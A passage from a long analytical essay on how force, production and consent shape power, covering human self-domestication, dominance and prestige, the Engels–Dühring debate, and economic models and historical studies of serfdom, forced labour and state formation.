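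The evidence for this process, which biologists call self-domestication, is also disputed. *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* recounts that earlier scientists often dismissed the idea because it had vague criteria, no mechanism and only one example. Bonobos seemed to be a second example, but Mouginot and Bryon's findings weaken it, and Hare accepts that parts of the hypothesis need refining. Supporters also point to physical changes that resemble those in domestic animals. Kimbrough, Myers and Robson (2021), in *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication*, list shorter faces, smaller teeth and a smaller braincase. Biologists disagree about whether domestic animals share a consistent set of such traits, and teeth may have shrunk because people began to cook. If the smaller braincase does belong on the list, it is hard to reconcile with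 any simple account in which growing brains made people gentle.

Executions leave almost no trace in fossils, so Wrangham's mechanism may never be more than plausible. Boehm's evidence is firmer because anthropologists have watched living people restrain bullies. However, modern foragers may differ from those of 300,000 years ago.

### Two routes to influence

Most contests for rank are now nonviolent. In *Two Ways to the Top* (2013), Joey Cheng and colleagues studied how people gain influence among strangers. They put 191 students into small same-sex groups and had them rank 15 items, such as oxygen and matches, by how useful each would be after a crash on the moon. Each student ranked the items alone, and then the group had 20 minutes to agree on a ranking. The researchers measured influence by how closely the group's ranking matched each member's private one, and by asking members and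 outside observers how influential each member was.

Students had more influence if the others rated them as dominant, meaning forceful and somewhat intimidating, or as prestigious, meaning respected for their skill. The two ratings were almost unrelated, and group members liked the prestigious students but not the dominant ones. In a second experiment, 59 people watched clips of the discussions, and eye tracking showed that they looked longer at both the dominant and the prestigious students.

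So an overbearing person can lead a group without being liked. But nobody could dismiss or hurt the students, so they had little to fear, and the experiment is probably better evidence about pushy behaviour than about dominance backed by real threats. It also doesn't show that clever people choose prestige. In an earlier study of college athletes, Cheng and colleagues linked prestige to achievement and giving advice, and dominance to narcissism and aggression. Prestige is therefore the more natural route for someone with knowledge to offer, although a clever person can also gain dominance by learning whom to frighten.

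### Politicians and chief executives

Zador and LeCun write that people who seek power "are rarely the smartest among us". Researchers can use Sweden's conscription tests, which also supplied the evidence on violent crime, to check this claim for men who gained power.

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó et al., 2017) matched the scores to election records. On the army's nine-point scale, where the average man scores 5, members of parliament averaged between 6 and 7. Politicians also outscored their own brothers, so a privileged upbringing doesn't explain the whole advantage. Doctors scored higher than members of parliament, averaging more than 7.

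Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, used data on more than a million men. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, and in the top 5% on a measure that combined cognitive ability with height and a psychologist's rating of traits such as persistence and emotional stability. But for every man who ran a large company, more than a hundred other managers scored higher on the combined measure than the median chief executive did.

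The saying is therefore true but easy to misread. Suppose a country of a million men has 1,000 leaders, whose intelligence scores average one standard deviation above everyone else's with the same spread. That gap is close to the figure for large-company executives. Only about 18 of the leaders would be among the country's 1,000 cleverest men, yet those cleverest men would be 18 times as likely to lead as the average man. Almost any powerful group would look unexceptional if judged by how many of the very cleverest it included, because there are few top jobs and luck, ambition and connections also help decide who gets them.

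These records can't show whether intelligence makes people want power. Clever men may seek office more often, or voters and company boards may prefer them. The differences in intelligence among Swedish men are tiny compared with those between species. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but people decide whether the chimpanzees' forest is cut down. Human power over other animals rests on language, numbers and inherited technology as well as individual intelligence, so it doesn't follow that the cleverest person will rule the rest.

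Swedish politicians need votes, and Swedish executives need the confidence of their boards. Both are closer to prestige than to dominance, even though the police enforce the laws that politicians pass. A man who takes office with a militia is selected differently, and army psychologists have not assessed a representative sample of warlords.

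## Whether force or production comes first

A warlord's militia depends on people who produce its food and rifles. In the 1870s, two German socialists disagreed over whether this means production comes before force. Eugen Dühring, a Berlin lecturer with a growing following in the socialist party, thought force came first. Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, who had spent nearly twenty years in the Manchester cotton trade, thought production did.

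### Crusoe's sword

Dühring's example was Robinson Crusoe, the castaway in Daniel Defoe's novel. In Dühring's version, Crusoe enslaves Friday "sword in hand". Friday works for Crusoe because Crusoe has overpowered him, so the political relationship comes first and the economic one follows. Dühring took the same view of whole societies. He traced property back to an original act of enslavement and regarded wage labour as a milder form of slavery. Readers now encounter these views mostly through Engels's *Anti-Dühring* (1877), which quotes them mainly to ridicule them.

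Engels began with Crusoe's purpose in enslaving Friday. If Friday can grow 15 sacks of grain a year and needs 10 to live on, Crusoe gains 5 sacks by owning him. If Friday could grow only 10, Crusoe would have no use for him. Force is therefore the means and economic gain the aim, and Engels thought the aim was more fundamental. But this explains only why Crusoe wants a slave. Friday would like 5 extra sacks too, and Crusoe is the master because he has the sword.

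A master also needs more than a sword. He has to supply tools, and food until the harvest, so some people must already own more than others before slavery can begin. Engels thought that early peoples had killed their prisoners of war and began to keep them only once a prisoner could produce more than he ate. He also argued that slavery in the United States rested far less on force than on the English cotton industry, and that it died out where it didn't pay. Demand for cotton does explain why planters wanted more slaves. It doesn't explain why the slaves stayed, which had much more to do with patrols and whips. (The same distinction matters in the history of serfdom.)

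Dühring had claimed that nobody ever farmed large tracts of land without slaves or serfs. Engels answered that village communities had done so from India to Ireland, and that free settlers had opened up most of North America and the lands east of the Elbe to farming. These are good examples of farming without forced labour, but the settlers' land had been taken by force. Germans had taken the land beyond the Elbe from the Slavs, as Engels mentions in passing, and settlers took North America from the people already living there.

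### Gunpowder and armoured ships

Engels also asked where Crusoe got the sword. If Crusoe can have one without explanation, Engels argued, then Friday could appear one day with a loaded revolver and make Crusoe do the work. Somebody has to produce weapons, and Engels inferred that whoever produces better ones defeats whoever produces worse ones.

His main historical example was gunpowder, which reached western Europe in the early fourteenth century. Making guns took industry and money, and the townspeople had both. The towns, and the kings they supported, therefore used cannon against the nobles. Artillery broke through castle walls that had kept everyone out, and bullets went through the knights' armour. But it took more than three hundred years to develop a musket good enough to replace the pike throughout the infantry.

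Engels thought that the kind of soldiers an army can field also depends on the society they come from. Eighteenth-century princes relied on mercenaries who would desert if they could, so officers marched them in rigid lines at 75 paces a minute. The American rebels weren't drilled this way, but many knew how to hunt and they were fighting for their own interests, so they could scatter through the woods and shoot from cover. Revolutionary France had huge numbers of badly trained men and sent them forward in columns, which moved faster than the old lines and could cross rough ground.

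The navy was Engels's clearest example. In about twenty years, wooden sailing ships had given way to armoured steamers of 8,000 or 9,000 tons, some with iron plates two feet thick. Only three steelworks in Europe could make the heaviest guns, and two of them were in England. Engels pointed out that the engineer now mattered more on board than the captain.

These examples show that force depends on production somewhere, but not that the best producer ends up with the best weapons. In Defoe's novel, Crusoe takes his weapons from a shipwreck and couldn't have made any of them. Engels notes that English yards had built every armoured ship in the Turkish navy, so the sultan had a modern fleet without a modern industry. He had paid for it partly with foreign loans, and his government defaulted in 1875, which gives Engels some support. Guerrillas may not even need to pay for their weapons. Arendt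 (1969) points out in *Reflections on Violence* that the National Liberation Front in Vietnam long fought the Americans with American-made weapons.

In *Rise of the war machines* (2021), Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues tested more systematically what leads to better weapons. They recorded which military technologies 373 societies used over almost 10,000 years before the industrial revolution. Weapons improved as the world's population grew, as iron and horse riding spread, and in places closer to the trade routes across Asia. The size of a state and the sophistication of its government made little difference. Engels was therefore right to connect weapons with technology in general, but a small society could acquire good weapons if it was in contact with neighbours that had them. The study doesn't cover the factory-built weapons that impressed Engels most, which were much harder to copy.

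After the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, Engels also wrongly predicted that no further improvement in land weapons could be revolutionary. He reasoned that rifles could already hit individual men at any useful range and took less time to load than to aim. Within about forty years, armies had fast-firing machine guns, tanks and aircraft. The mistake leaves his point about industry intact, since factories made the tanks, but it undermines his hope that conscription would permanently arm the people and let them overpower their rulers. Soldiers did turn on their governments in Russia in 1917 and Germany in 1918, but the balance between crowds and armies has kept changing with the weapons.

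### Whoever holds the sword may take the workshop

Suppose a smith makes a sword, and the buyer uses it to seize the smithy. The sword had an economic cause, but it also changed who owns the smithy. If the new owner then orders the smith to stop making ploughs, force has also determined what the smithy produces. Similarly, towns had paid for many cannon, but in much of Europe kings ended up in command of the artillery and taxed the towns more heavily than before.

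Engels knew that force could have effects of its own. He mentioned the Christian conquerors of Moorish Spain, who let most of an elaborate irrigation system go to ruin. But he treated such cases as rare, and thought that a state which worked against economic development would lose in the end. He cited the French monarchy, which fell in the revolution that began in 1789, and the Russian tsar, who couldn't maintain his army without borrowing from western Europe. The tsar's government lasted another forty years, so a state could work against economic development for longer than a subject's whole working life before it lost.

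Marx had already given force a larger role in *Capital Volume One*, which describes how governments used colonies, taxes and public debt to hurry Europe into capitalism, and calls force "itself an economic power". Ten years later, Engels wrote that one could explain the whole process without robbery, force or the state. The two statements are compatible if Engels meant only that capitalism could have arisen peacefully. By 1890 Engels was closer to Marx's view. In a letter in *Marx-Engels Correspondence 1890*, he described the economy and the state as unequal forces that act on each other, and asked why socialists would seek political power if it had no economic effect.

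The anarchist writer William Gillis (2021), in *Anti-Engels (or Anti-Anti-Duhring Aktion)*, defends something close to Dühring's position. He doubts that trade alone would have produced a large class with nothing to live on but wages. In a market without force, he argues, competition cuts profits and neighbours can refuse to recognise a monopolist's claims, so employers needed the state to drive people off the land and leave them desperate. He cites the economist Gustave de Molinari, quoted by Marx, who complained that where colonies had freed their slaves without introducing some new compulsion, workers demanded such high wages that many sugar planters closed down.

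Gillis also questions whether better producers usually win. Raiders with simple weapons can surround a rich walled city and starve it. Rulers also don't always want more production. A state that lives on grain taxes may burn a crop that feeds more people per hour of work than grain does, because the tax collector can't easily count or seize it. Engels could answer that such a state will lose to a more productive one. Gillis replies that this answer assumes a world of states at war, and so assumes the importance of force that Engels set out to deny.

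The grain example is a good one because it shows force determining which technology was used. Gillis goes too far when he says capitalism would never have arisen without existing power structures, since nobody can observe a Europe in which lords and kings left the markets alone. He also weakens both Dühring's case and Engels's, because he thinks people gain power without weapons, by lying or by controlling who talks to whom, and often enjoy dominating others even when it earns them nothing.

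Statistical evidence favours a mixture of the two. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity in human history* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) compared 17 possible reasons why societies became larger and more complex, in more than 100,000 combinations. The best-supported explanation combined more productive farming with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry. This is what one would expect if armies both depended on grain and captured it. But both of Turchin's studies use the same historical databank, Seshat. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* found that six of the eight quantitative studies it reviewed on this subject used Seshat, and studies that share a databank are not independent checks on one another.

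### Do rulers depend on consent?

Engels also argued that the ruled have always outnumbered their rulers, so the real force must lie with the ruled, and he thought this enough to make Dühring's theory absurd. The Scottish philosopher David Hume had started from the same observation in 1741, writing in *Of the First Principles of Government* that "Force is always on the side of the governed", which leaves rulers with nothing to support them but opinion. A Roman emperor might drive unarmed subjects like cattle, but he had to persuade his own guards. Even a feared tyrant can hurt very few people with his own hands, so those who fear him are really afraid of what other people will do on his orders.

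Nearly two centuries before Hume, Étienne de La Boétie, then a young French law student, drew a more radical conclusion in the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*. He pointed out that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, and that his subjects supply all the others. They can therefore bring him down without attacking him. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed", La Boétie told them, and the tyrant will fall like a statue that has lost its pedestal. But he allowed that a nation defeated in war may have no choice but to obey.

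The political theorist Hannah Arendt gave this view its best-known modern form. She used "power" for people's ability to act together and "violence" for harm that depends on weapons and other tools. She thought masters ruled slaves who outnumbered them because the masters were organised, not because they were better armed. During the 1968 protests in France, President de Gaulle left Paris to see his generals. Arendt thought he went because an order would not have been enough and he had to win their support with concessions.

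But people can obey a ruler without consenting to him. Suppose a guard can fire ten shots before a crowd reaches him, and each shot kills one person. If 1,000 people rush him together, each has a 1% chance of dying. If 20 do, the chance is 50%, and anyone who goes alone will certainly die. All 1,000 may hate the ruler and know that together they would win, yet each stays at home because he expects the others to. This is a coordination problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do. The advice to "resolve to serve no more" is therefore good only if everyone follows it at the same time.

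Hume thought that almost every government on record had begun in conquest or usurpation. In *Of the Original Contract*, he explained how a usurper with an army or a faction can rule a hundred times as many people as support him. The usurper prevents his enemies from meeting or learning how many they are. Even his own agents may want him gone, but "their ignorance of each other's intention keeps them in awe". Hume's "opinion" therefore includes each person's guess about everyone else, which may keep a regime in place that nobody likes.

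La Boétie also noticed how a minority solves its own coordination problem. He argued that a tyrant owes his position to five or six close associates rather than to guards and weapons, since more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by them. Six hundred people profit under these associates, and six thousand under the six hundred. Each of them takes orders from a superior and would lose something if the ruler fell. The peasants have more men but no such chain of command, which is why Engels's argument from numbers fails.

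Better weapons also change the calculation. If the guard could fire 500 shots, half the crowd would die even if everyone charged at once. Arendt accepted that one machine-gunner can hold off hundreds of well-organised people, and that Gandhi's methods would have ended in massacre against Stalin. But she insisted that a gun can produce instant obedience and never power. That is true only in her special sense of "power", because most people would say that a man whom everyone instantly obeys has it. She also saw robot soldiers as one possible exception to her view that violence depends on support, because a ruler who had them would have no guards to persuade.

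### Three versions of the claim

The claim that force comes first could mean that force is necessary for power, that it is sufficient, or that it is the ultimate cause of who has power.

Not every kind of influence requires force. People follow skilled hunters and believe clever liars. Engels thought the earliest officials gained authority by settling disputes and managing the water supply, which may well be true in some places. But to keep governing people who would rather refuse, a ruler must be able to compel some of them. He must also keep armed rivals out or have a protector who will. Even Hume, who emphasized the role of opinion, thought a chieftain who could only persuade hardly had a government.

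Force isn't sufficient by itself, because soldiers have to be willing to obey and somebody has to feed and arm them. How a ruler organises the soldiers also affects what kind of regime he can run. But once he has loyal troops and supplies, he may not need anyone else's consent. In 1968 the people of Czechoslovakia resisted a Soviet invasion almost entirely without violence, but the invasion succeeded, and the Soviet-backed government lasted until 1989.

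The claim that force is the ultimate cause fails because armies need food and metal. Engels's opposite claim, that production is the ultimate cause, also fails, because the farmer who grew an army's grain may have farmed land that an earlier army won for him. In another letter in *Marx-Engels Correspondence 1890*, Engels conceded that economic necessity alone could hardly explain why Brandenburg, of all the small states of northern Germany, became a great power. He still held that economic causes were decisive in the last instance. No historical record goes back far enough to test that, and the answer would make little difference to Friday, who has to deal with an armed man either way.

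## How force decides who works for whom

Friday's position, working for an armed man he couldn't safely leave, was once common. In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) note that slavery and forced labour were the most common ways of getting work done in ancient Egypt, Greece and Rome. Much of rural Europe later relied on serfs, peasants who owed labour or dues to a lord and usually couldn't leave his land without permission. Serfdom lasted into the nineteenth century in some countries.

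Forced labour still exists in every region of the world. The latest estimate is that 27.6 million people, or 3.5 in every thousand, were in forced labour on any given day in 2021 (*Global Estimates of Modern Slavery*, 2022, by the UN's International Labour Organization, Walk Free and the International Organization for Migration). Private employers and other private actors were responsible for 86% of it, and states for the rest.

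Few people in forced labour are held by direct violence. The most common method, which 36% had experienced, was for the employer to withhold wages, so that anyone who left would lose them. One in five had faced threats of dismissal, while violence and confinement were less common. Under a narrow definition of coercion, a threat of dismissal is usually hard bargaining, so the total probably includes some people who are not held by force. Withholding wages is different because it makes leaving worse. It works only if no court will make the employer pay, which may be one reason adult migrants are more than three times as likely as other workers to be in forced labour.

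### Free land and unfree peasants

Force is expensive, but Evsey Domar (1970) argued in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* that landowners use it when land is plentiful and workers are scarce, because hiring people is then unprofitable.

Suppose a peasant family can grow 20 sacks of grain a year on free land and needs 10 to live on. It won't work for anyone who pays less than 20, and it would grow no more than 20 for an employer, so no employer would gain by hiring it. If the government gave all the land to a class of owners, the family would have to work for one of them, but the owners would bid against one another for scarce workers until the wage was back near 20. An owner can pay 10 and keep 10 only if the family can't leave. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together, though any two can. The northern American colonies had the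 first two, and Russia ended up with the first and the third.

Russia was his main example. From the fifteenth century Moscow was almost constantly at war, and taxes couldn't support the army it needed. The government gave its soldiers land and expected them to live off the peasants. But its conquests along the Volga had opened up better soil, and peasants left the central regions in large numbers. Great lords also lured workers away from the soldiers' smaller estates with privileges and protection. Under pressure from the soldiers, the government gradually took away the peasants' right to move, and it forced them to stay largely so that they would feed the army. The peasants had been free in 1550, and a century later they were serfs.

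Domar also explained why slavery can survive even if free people work better. Say a free worker grows 20 sacks a year and costs 15 in wages, while a slave grows 14 and costs 8 to keep. The country loses 6 sacks a year for each slave, but the owner makes 6 sacks from a slave and only 5 from a free worker. Slavery can therefore stay profitable for owners long after it has become a loss to the country, whereas Engels thought it died out where it was unprofitable. In a poor country without technical progress, Domar expected slavery to end when the population had grown so much that a free worker cost little more than a slave, since owners would then gain nothing by owning people.

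He admitted a large gap in the argument. Scarce labour gives landowners a reason to want serfs, but they also need a government willing and able to hold peasants in place, and he couldn't explain when they would get one. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism*, Conning later turned the hypothesis into a formal model in which the outcome also depends on technology and on who owned the land to begin with.

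### After the Black Death

Serfdom faded in western Europe after the plague of the late 1340s, which left plenty of land and too few people to work it. On Domar's reasoning, serfdom should have tightened under these conditions, and he conceded that his hypothesis was "of little value" in explaining why it faded. He suggested that some English estates had lost far more of their peasants than others. Landowners desperate for tenants wanted peasants to be free to move, so landowners couldn't present the government with a united demand.

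Other scholars thought labor scarcity itself had freed the serfs. The historian Michael Postan, and later the economists Douglass North and Robert Thomas, pointed out that a serf could now find an empty farm or a job in a town, so his lord had to treat him better or lose him.

But in much of eastern Europe, serfdom grew harsher over the following centuries. The historian Robert Brenner objected in 1976 that a shortage of workers couldn't explain why serfdom declined in one half of the continent and intensified in the other. He thought the outcome depended on whether lords or peasants proved stronger in the class struggle. This is a good objection to the view that scarcity always has the same effect, but scarcity could still matter, because it might push in two directions at once.

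### A model of guns and wages

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, scarcity has two opposing effects. An employer first buys a quantity of "guns", g, which stands for anything that makes leaving worse, such as guards, confiscated identity papers or a court that favors him. He then offers a worker a contract. A worker who refuses suffers harm g and then gets the outside option, u, so refusing is worth u − g.

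A worker who accepts decides how hard to work. Effort, a, is the chance that the job succeeds and produces output worth x. If it fails, it produces nothing. The employer sees only the result, so he pays a wage w after success and inflicts a punishment p after failure. If effort costs the worker c(a), accepting the contract is worth

a × w − (1 − a) × p − c(a).

Slightly more effort makes the wage slightly more likely and the punishment less likely. The worker therefore adds effort until the gap between the two outcomes, w + p, equals c′(a), the cost of a little more effort. The employer has no reason to make the contract better than refusal, so he sets its value equal to u − g. Replacing p with c′(a) − w then gives the wage:

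w = (1 − a)c′(a) + c(a) + u − g.

Each extra gun lowers the wage by one unit. The employer pays the wage only after success, so the gun saves him *a* on average, where *a* is the probability of success. He buys guns until the cost of one more equals *a*.

Coercion and effort rise together because an employer who wants hard work has to pay the wage often, so he gains more from pushing it down. A lower wage also makes hard work cheaper to ask for. In the model, an employer buys fewer guns when the worker's outside option improves. Effort becomes more expensive, so he settles for less of it, pays the wage less often and has less use for guns.

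Coercion also lowers total welfare, counting employer and worker equally. If effort stays the same, w + p must stay the same, so a gun that cuts the wage by one unit raises the punishment by one unit. The worker loses a unit whether the work succeeds or fails, but the employer gains it only after success. The extra punishment after failure benefits nobody, and the guns themselves cost money. Any additional effort can't make up for these losses, because without guns the worker gets u however much effort the contract calls for, so the employer would already have paid for any extra effort worth having.

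### A worked example

Let effort cost 2a² and guns cost g²/2. One more gun then costs g, so the employer buys guns until g = a, and the number for guns is also the number for effort. Putting this into his profit, a(x − w) − g²/2, and choosing the most profitable effort gives

6a² − 7a + (x − u) = 0.

| | Guns and effort | Wage after success | Punishment after failure | Value to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
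| x = 1, u = 0 | 0.167 | 0.444 | 0.222 | −0.167 |
| Better outside option (u = 0.1) | 0.147 | 0.498 | 0.090 | −0.047 |
| More valuable output (x = 1.1) | 0.187 | 0.491 | 0.257 | −0.187 |
| Both | 0.167 | 0.544 | 0.122 | −0.067 |

If the employer in the first row had no guns, effort would be 0.140, his profit would be 0.067 and the worker would get 0. With guns, effort rises by about a fifth and profit rises by 0.012 to 0.079, but the worker loses 0.167. The economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman found that slaves in the American South were highly productive, and argued that slavery may have been efficient. In this example coerced workers do produce more, but the system is still very wasteful, because the worker loses about 14 times what the employer gains.

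In the third row the worker earns more after success than in the first but is worse off. Good pay is therefore weak evidence that workers are free or content. This also implies that a coerced worker is better off with a less productive employer, whereas free workers usually do better at a more productive firm.

A shortage of labour can raise both x, the value of a successful harvest, and u, the value of a worker's outside option. Fewer workers grow less grain, so its price rises and x increases. This is Domar's effect, and by itself it raises guns from 0.167 to 0.187. Wages elsewhere also rise, which increases u. This is the effect Postan had in mind, and by itself it lowers guns to 0.147. If x and u rise by the same amount, guns don't change, because they depend only on the difference between the two. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that in the west the plague mainly improved outside options.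 In the east, towns were few and weak, while western Europeans were eager to buy eastern grain, so the value of output rose more than the value of escape.

Brenner's class struggle also fits into the model, through the cost of guns. If peasant resistance or a hostile king doubled that cost, the employer in the first row would buy only 0.076 guns instead of 0.167. Acemoglu and Wolitzky take the cost as given, much as Domar did with the government's behaviour, so the model can't explain why lords were stronger in one country than in another. Their answer to Brenner shows that scarcity could have had opposite effects in east and west, but doesn't prove that it did.

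### Bohemian villages and Baltic plagues

Klein and Ogilvie (2017), in *Was Domar Right?*, tested Domar's hypothesis within one country, where every village had the same government. They used a 1757 tax register covering 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. About 84% of the villages owed forced labour. The average village had 13 households and owed its landlord 27 days of human labour a week, or about two days per household. Many households also had to bring draft animals.

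Villages with more land per household owed more labour. Klein and Ogilvie describe the effect as "not huge, but nor was it trivial". It was much larger when they counted the work of animals, and it weakened where labour was already very scarce. Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021) got the same basic result in a revised version of the study. They argue that forced labour is unlikely to have caused the differences in land, because medieval charters had fixed the number and size of farms in most villages and serfs couldn't simply move to a village with more room.

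However, households with larger farms owed more labour by rule, and only the largest had to supply animals. So the result may partly reflect higher rents on bigger farms rather than landlords' response to scarce workers.

The Bohemian evidence also shows how much the outside option depended on the state. Each landlord wanted to keep his own serfs but would gladly have taken his neighbour's, so the government required landlords to return runaways. It also helped them put down a general uprising in 1680. Runaways had few places to go anyway, since only 3 to 4% of Bohemians lived in towns of more than 5,000 people, compared with 17 to 19% of western Europeans. This fits Acemoglu and Wolitzky's account of the east. But Klein and colleagues point out that the records needed to compare outside options across countries don't survive, and the revised study no longer relies on the model.

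Plagues come closer to an experiment, because they change the number of workers suddenly. Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, studied three that struck Estonia between 1601 and 1712. The last killed about 57% of the population, but some manors lost nobody and others lost every serf. Within a county, none of the pre-plague conditions Raster checked, such as soil, climate and distance to roads, predicted which manors would suffer.

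Serfs' contracts recorded how many days of work a week they owed the lord for each haken, a unit of about six hectares that two to four households typically shared. In 1732 the average was 27.5 days. Manors that had lost one standard deviation more of their population demanded about 2.2 days more, an increase of 8%. When Raster used recorded plague deaths to isolate the effect of the disease, the estimate rose to about 5.3 days, or 20%, but the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 10 days. After the two earlier plagues, the corresponding differences were only about 0.2 and 0.5 days.

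All three results are in the direction Domar predicted, although the first two are too small to have mattered much to a serf. Labour is also measured in days per haken, and the survivors on manors with many deaths farmed less land, so the figure could have risen partly because lords kept demanding the same work from smaller farms. One would expect Domar to be right about Estonia, because its German-speaking lords controlled access to the towns and sent runaways back, and a serf who spoke Estonian was easy to recognise. Raster's results therefore can't show whether scarcity frees workers where escape is easier.

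Where peasants moved after abolition gives some idea of what they would have chosen as serfs. Estonia's lords ended serfdom between 1816 and 1819 and allowed peasants to move within the country, though they kept the labour dues for another thirty years or more. Peasants who moved went, on average, to manors that required 2.3 fewer days of labour per haken.

### Skills that help the worker, and skills that help the master

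The model has no term for intelligence, but a skill can raise the worker's output (x), his outside option (u) or both. In the example, a skill that adds 0.1 to the outside option makes the worker better off by 0.12, because the employer also buys fewer guns. A skill that adds 0.1 to output but is useless elsewhere makes him worse off by 0.02. A coerced worker therefore has reason to learn the roads and a foreign language, and to seem slow at the master's trade. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that he may even have reason to sabotage the master's equipment. The master, by contrast, gains by teaching skills that raise output more than they help the worker leave.

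General intelligence probably helps a serf both plan an escape and keep better accounts for the landlord, so the model doesn't predict whether greater intelligence brings more coercion or less. The law makes a large difference, because a skill that would earn good money anywhere is of little use to a worker whom every landlord has to send back. There is tentative evidence of this from Estonia. Army recruits from manors where the plague had led to heavier labour dues were less literate than other recruits, but only after serfdom was abolished. Raster's explanation is that people who could read were more likely to leave these manors once the law let them.

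Skilled slaves in ancient Rome are harder to explain. Romans owned doctors, teachers, secretaries and business managers. According to Plutarch, Marcus Crassus, one of the richest men in Rome, owned trained readers, silversmiths and stewards and supervised their education himself. The model predicts this, since Crassus would profit from the skills he was paying for. But it also predicts that more productive slaves face more coercion, whereas a Roman secretary generally faced much less physical threat than a slave in the mines. Masters often let skilled slaves manage some money, and many eventually used it to buy their freedom. Cicero freed his secretary Tiro, who later helped preserve his writings.

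One explanation, proposed by the economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea in 1984, is that punishment can make people work harder but is bad at making them careful. A whip may speed up digging, but fear doesn't make someone a better doctor, and a resentful doctor is dangerous. Fenoaltea noted that galleys sometimes used free crews because the best arrangement of oars needed skilled rowers. Bohemian landlords similarly used forced labour for simple jobs that were easy to supervise and paid wages for work that needed care. Another explanation, from Acemoglu and Wolitzky, is that coerced workers won't bother to learn skills that mainly benefit the master. A Roman owner could get round this by promising freedom, but their model leaves out that reward because it covers only a single job.

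Skill could bring a slave money, comfort and often freedom. But while he remained a slave, his owner could legally take the money back and send him to the mines.

The Ottoman sultans gave slaves far greater rewards. Their officials took boys from Christian families in the Balkans, converted them to Islam and trained the most promising to govern. Other slaves reached the palace by capture or purchase. One, Ibrahim, from Parga in Greece, became grand vizier, the sultan's chief minister, in 1523. For thirteen years he commanded armies, negotiated with foreign powers and lived in his own palace. In 1536 Sultan Suleiman had him strangled and seized his property.

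Ibrahim's career resembles the third row of the table, with high rewards for success and severe punishment for failure, although one man's life is hardly a test of the model. He was surely among the ablest people in the empire, but his abilities were worth most in the sultan's service, and he had nowhere else to take them. The armies he led belonged to Suleiman. Elsewhere, slave commanders whose troops were loyal to them rather than to their master sometimes took over the state.

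## How control of armed force shapes who rules

Suleiman could have his chief minister strangled because the army took its orders from the sultan. In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), the German sociologist Max Weber used this kind of control to define the modern state, as a group of people who successfully claim a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in their own territory. Others, such as nightclub bouncers, may use force only as far as the law allows. Weber added that force is neither the normal nor the only means a state uses, so his definition doesn't imply that people obey mainly out of fear.

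Few governments before modern times had a monopoly on violence. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues point out in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022) that early states often didn't try to establish one, or tried and failed. A medieval king usually couldn't fight a war unless his lords brought their own armies, and the same lords might march against him the next year.

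### Kings as racketeers

The American sociologist Charles Tilly thought the state's monopoly on force had grown out of something like organised crime. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), he defined a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges for reducing it. That definition covers both a gangster who sells a shopkeeper protection from the gangster's own men and a king who taxes his subjects to defend them in a war he provoked.

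In Tilly's account, kings built the modern state without setting out to, as they tried to beat their rivals. War was expensive. Kings could seize money for a while, but in the long run they needed regular taxes and people willing to lend to them. That required officials, and it gave kings a reason to want merchants to prosper. They also had to disarm their own lords. The Tudors broke up the private armies of the English nobility and razed its fortresses, and in the 1620s Cardinal Richelieu began a similar campaign in France. By the later eighteenth century most European monarchs had permanent armies far stronger than any other force in their territories.

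Tilly borrowed a calculation from the historian Frederic Lane to show who gained from a prince's protection. If a prince spends 50 million pounds holding off foreign enemies and keeping his subjects in line, but collects 75 million in taxes, he keeps 25 million as tribute. A merchant may still gain if he pays 10 pounds for protection that costs his foreign competitors 15. He then has a 5-pound advantage over them and a reason to support the prince.

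In Tilly's account, no king could govern anything larger than a small city-state with troops alone, so kings also gave local magnates offices and tax exemptions in return for their help. Popular resistance forced rulers to accept limits on their own conduct. Tilly acknowledged that his essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name".

### Weapons and the size of states

Turchin and colleagues offer such evidence from well beyond Europe. They used records of 373 societies in 35 regions, from 9600 BCE to 1900 CE, to measure each society's size, the number of levels in its hierarchy and how specialised its government was (whether it had full-time judges, for instance). They then looked for conditions in one century that predicted these measures in the next, after allowing for what the society was already like. This helps to separate causes from effects, though a third factor could still have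 driven both.

The spread of iron and cavalry was the strongest predictor of all three measures. The equation for size gives an idea of how much they mattered. It uses a scale on which one unit is a tenfold difference, and the arrival of both technologies adds 0.32 units in the first century, which makes a society about twice as large as it would otherwise have been. The effect then builds up. For a region that has farmed for 3,000 years and harvests 1.5 tons per hectare, the equation eventually settles at a size typical of about 70,000 people without iron and cavalry, and about 1.5 million with them. (These figures are rough, because the published coefficients are rounded.)

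Large states most often appeared about two thousand years after a region took up farming, whereas the biggest empires of the ancient world arose three or four centuries after cavalry reached their part of Eurasia. Farming also wasn't enough by itself to produce a large state. Of 88 regions where farming was common by 500 BCE, 23% had produced none by 1500 CE.

Turchin and colleagues also tested explanations that combined farming with trade, public works and other services a state might provide. These scored between 23 and 63 points worse on a standard measure of fit, where a gap of 10 means a model has essentially no support. Their best models accounted for about 90% of the variation, but that figure is inflated because the models included each society's own past, and large societies tend to stay large. Without those terms, the models accounted for between 58% and 71%.

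Iron's effect may have come partly through food, because it made better farm tools as well as better swords. The study also measures the intensity of warfare only indirectly, by the sophistication of weapons. Cavalry is a cleaner test because stateless people invented it on the steppe north of the Black Sea, so large states can't have been its original cause. Hawaii is a similar case. Four or more chiefdoms shared the islands when Captain Cook arrived in 1778, and one ruler, Kamehameha, united them soon after he obtained Western weapons.

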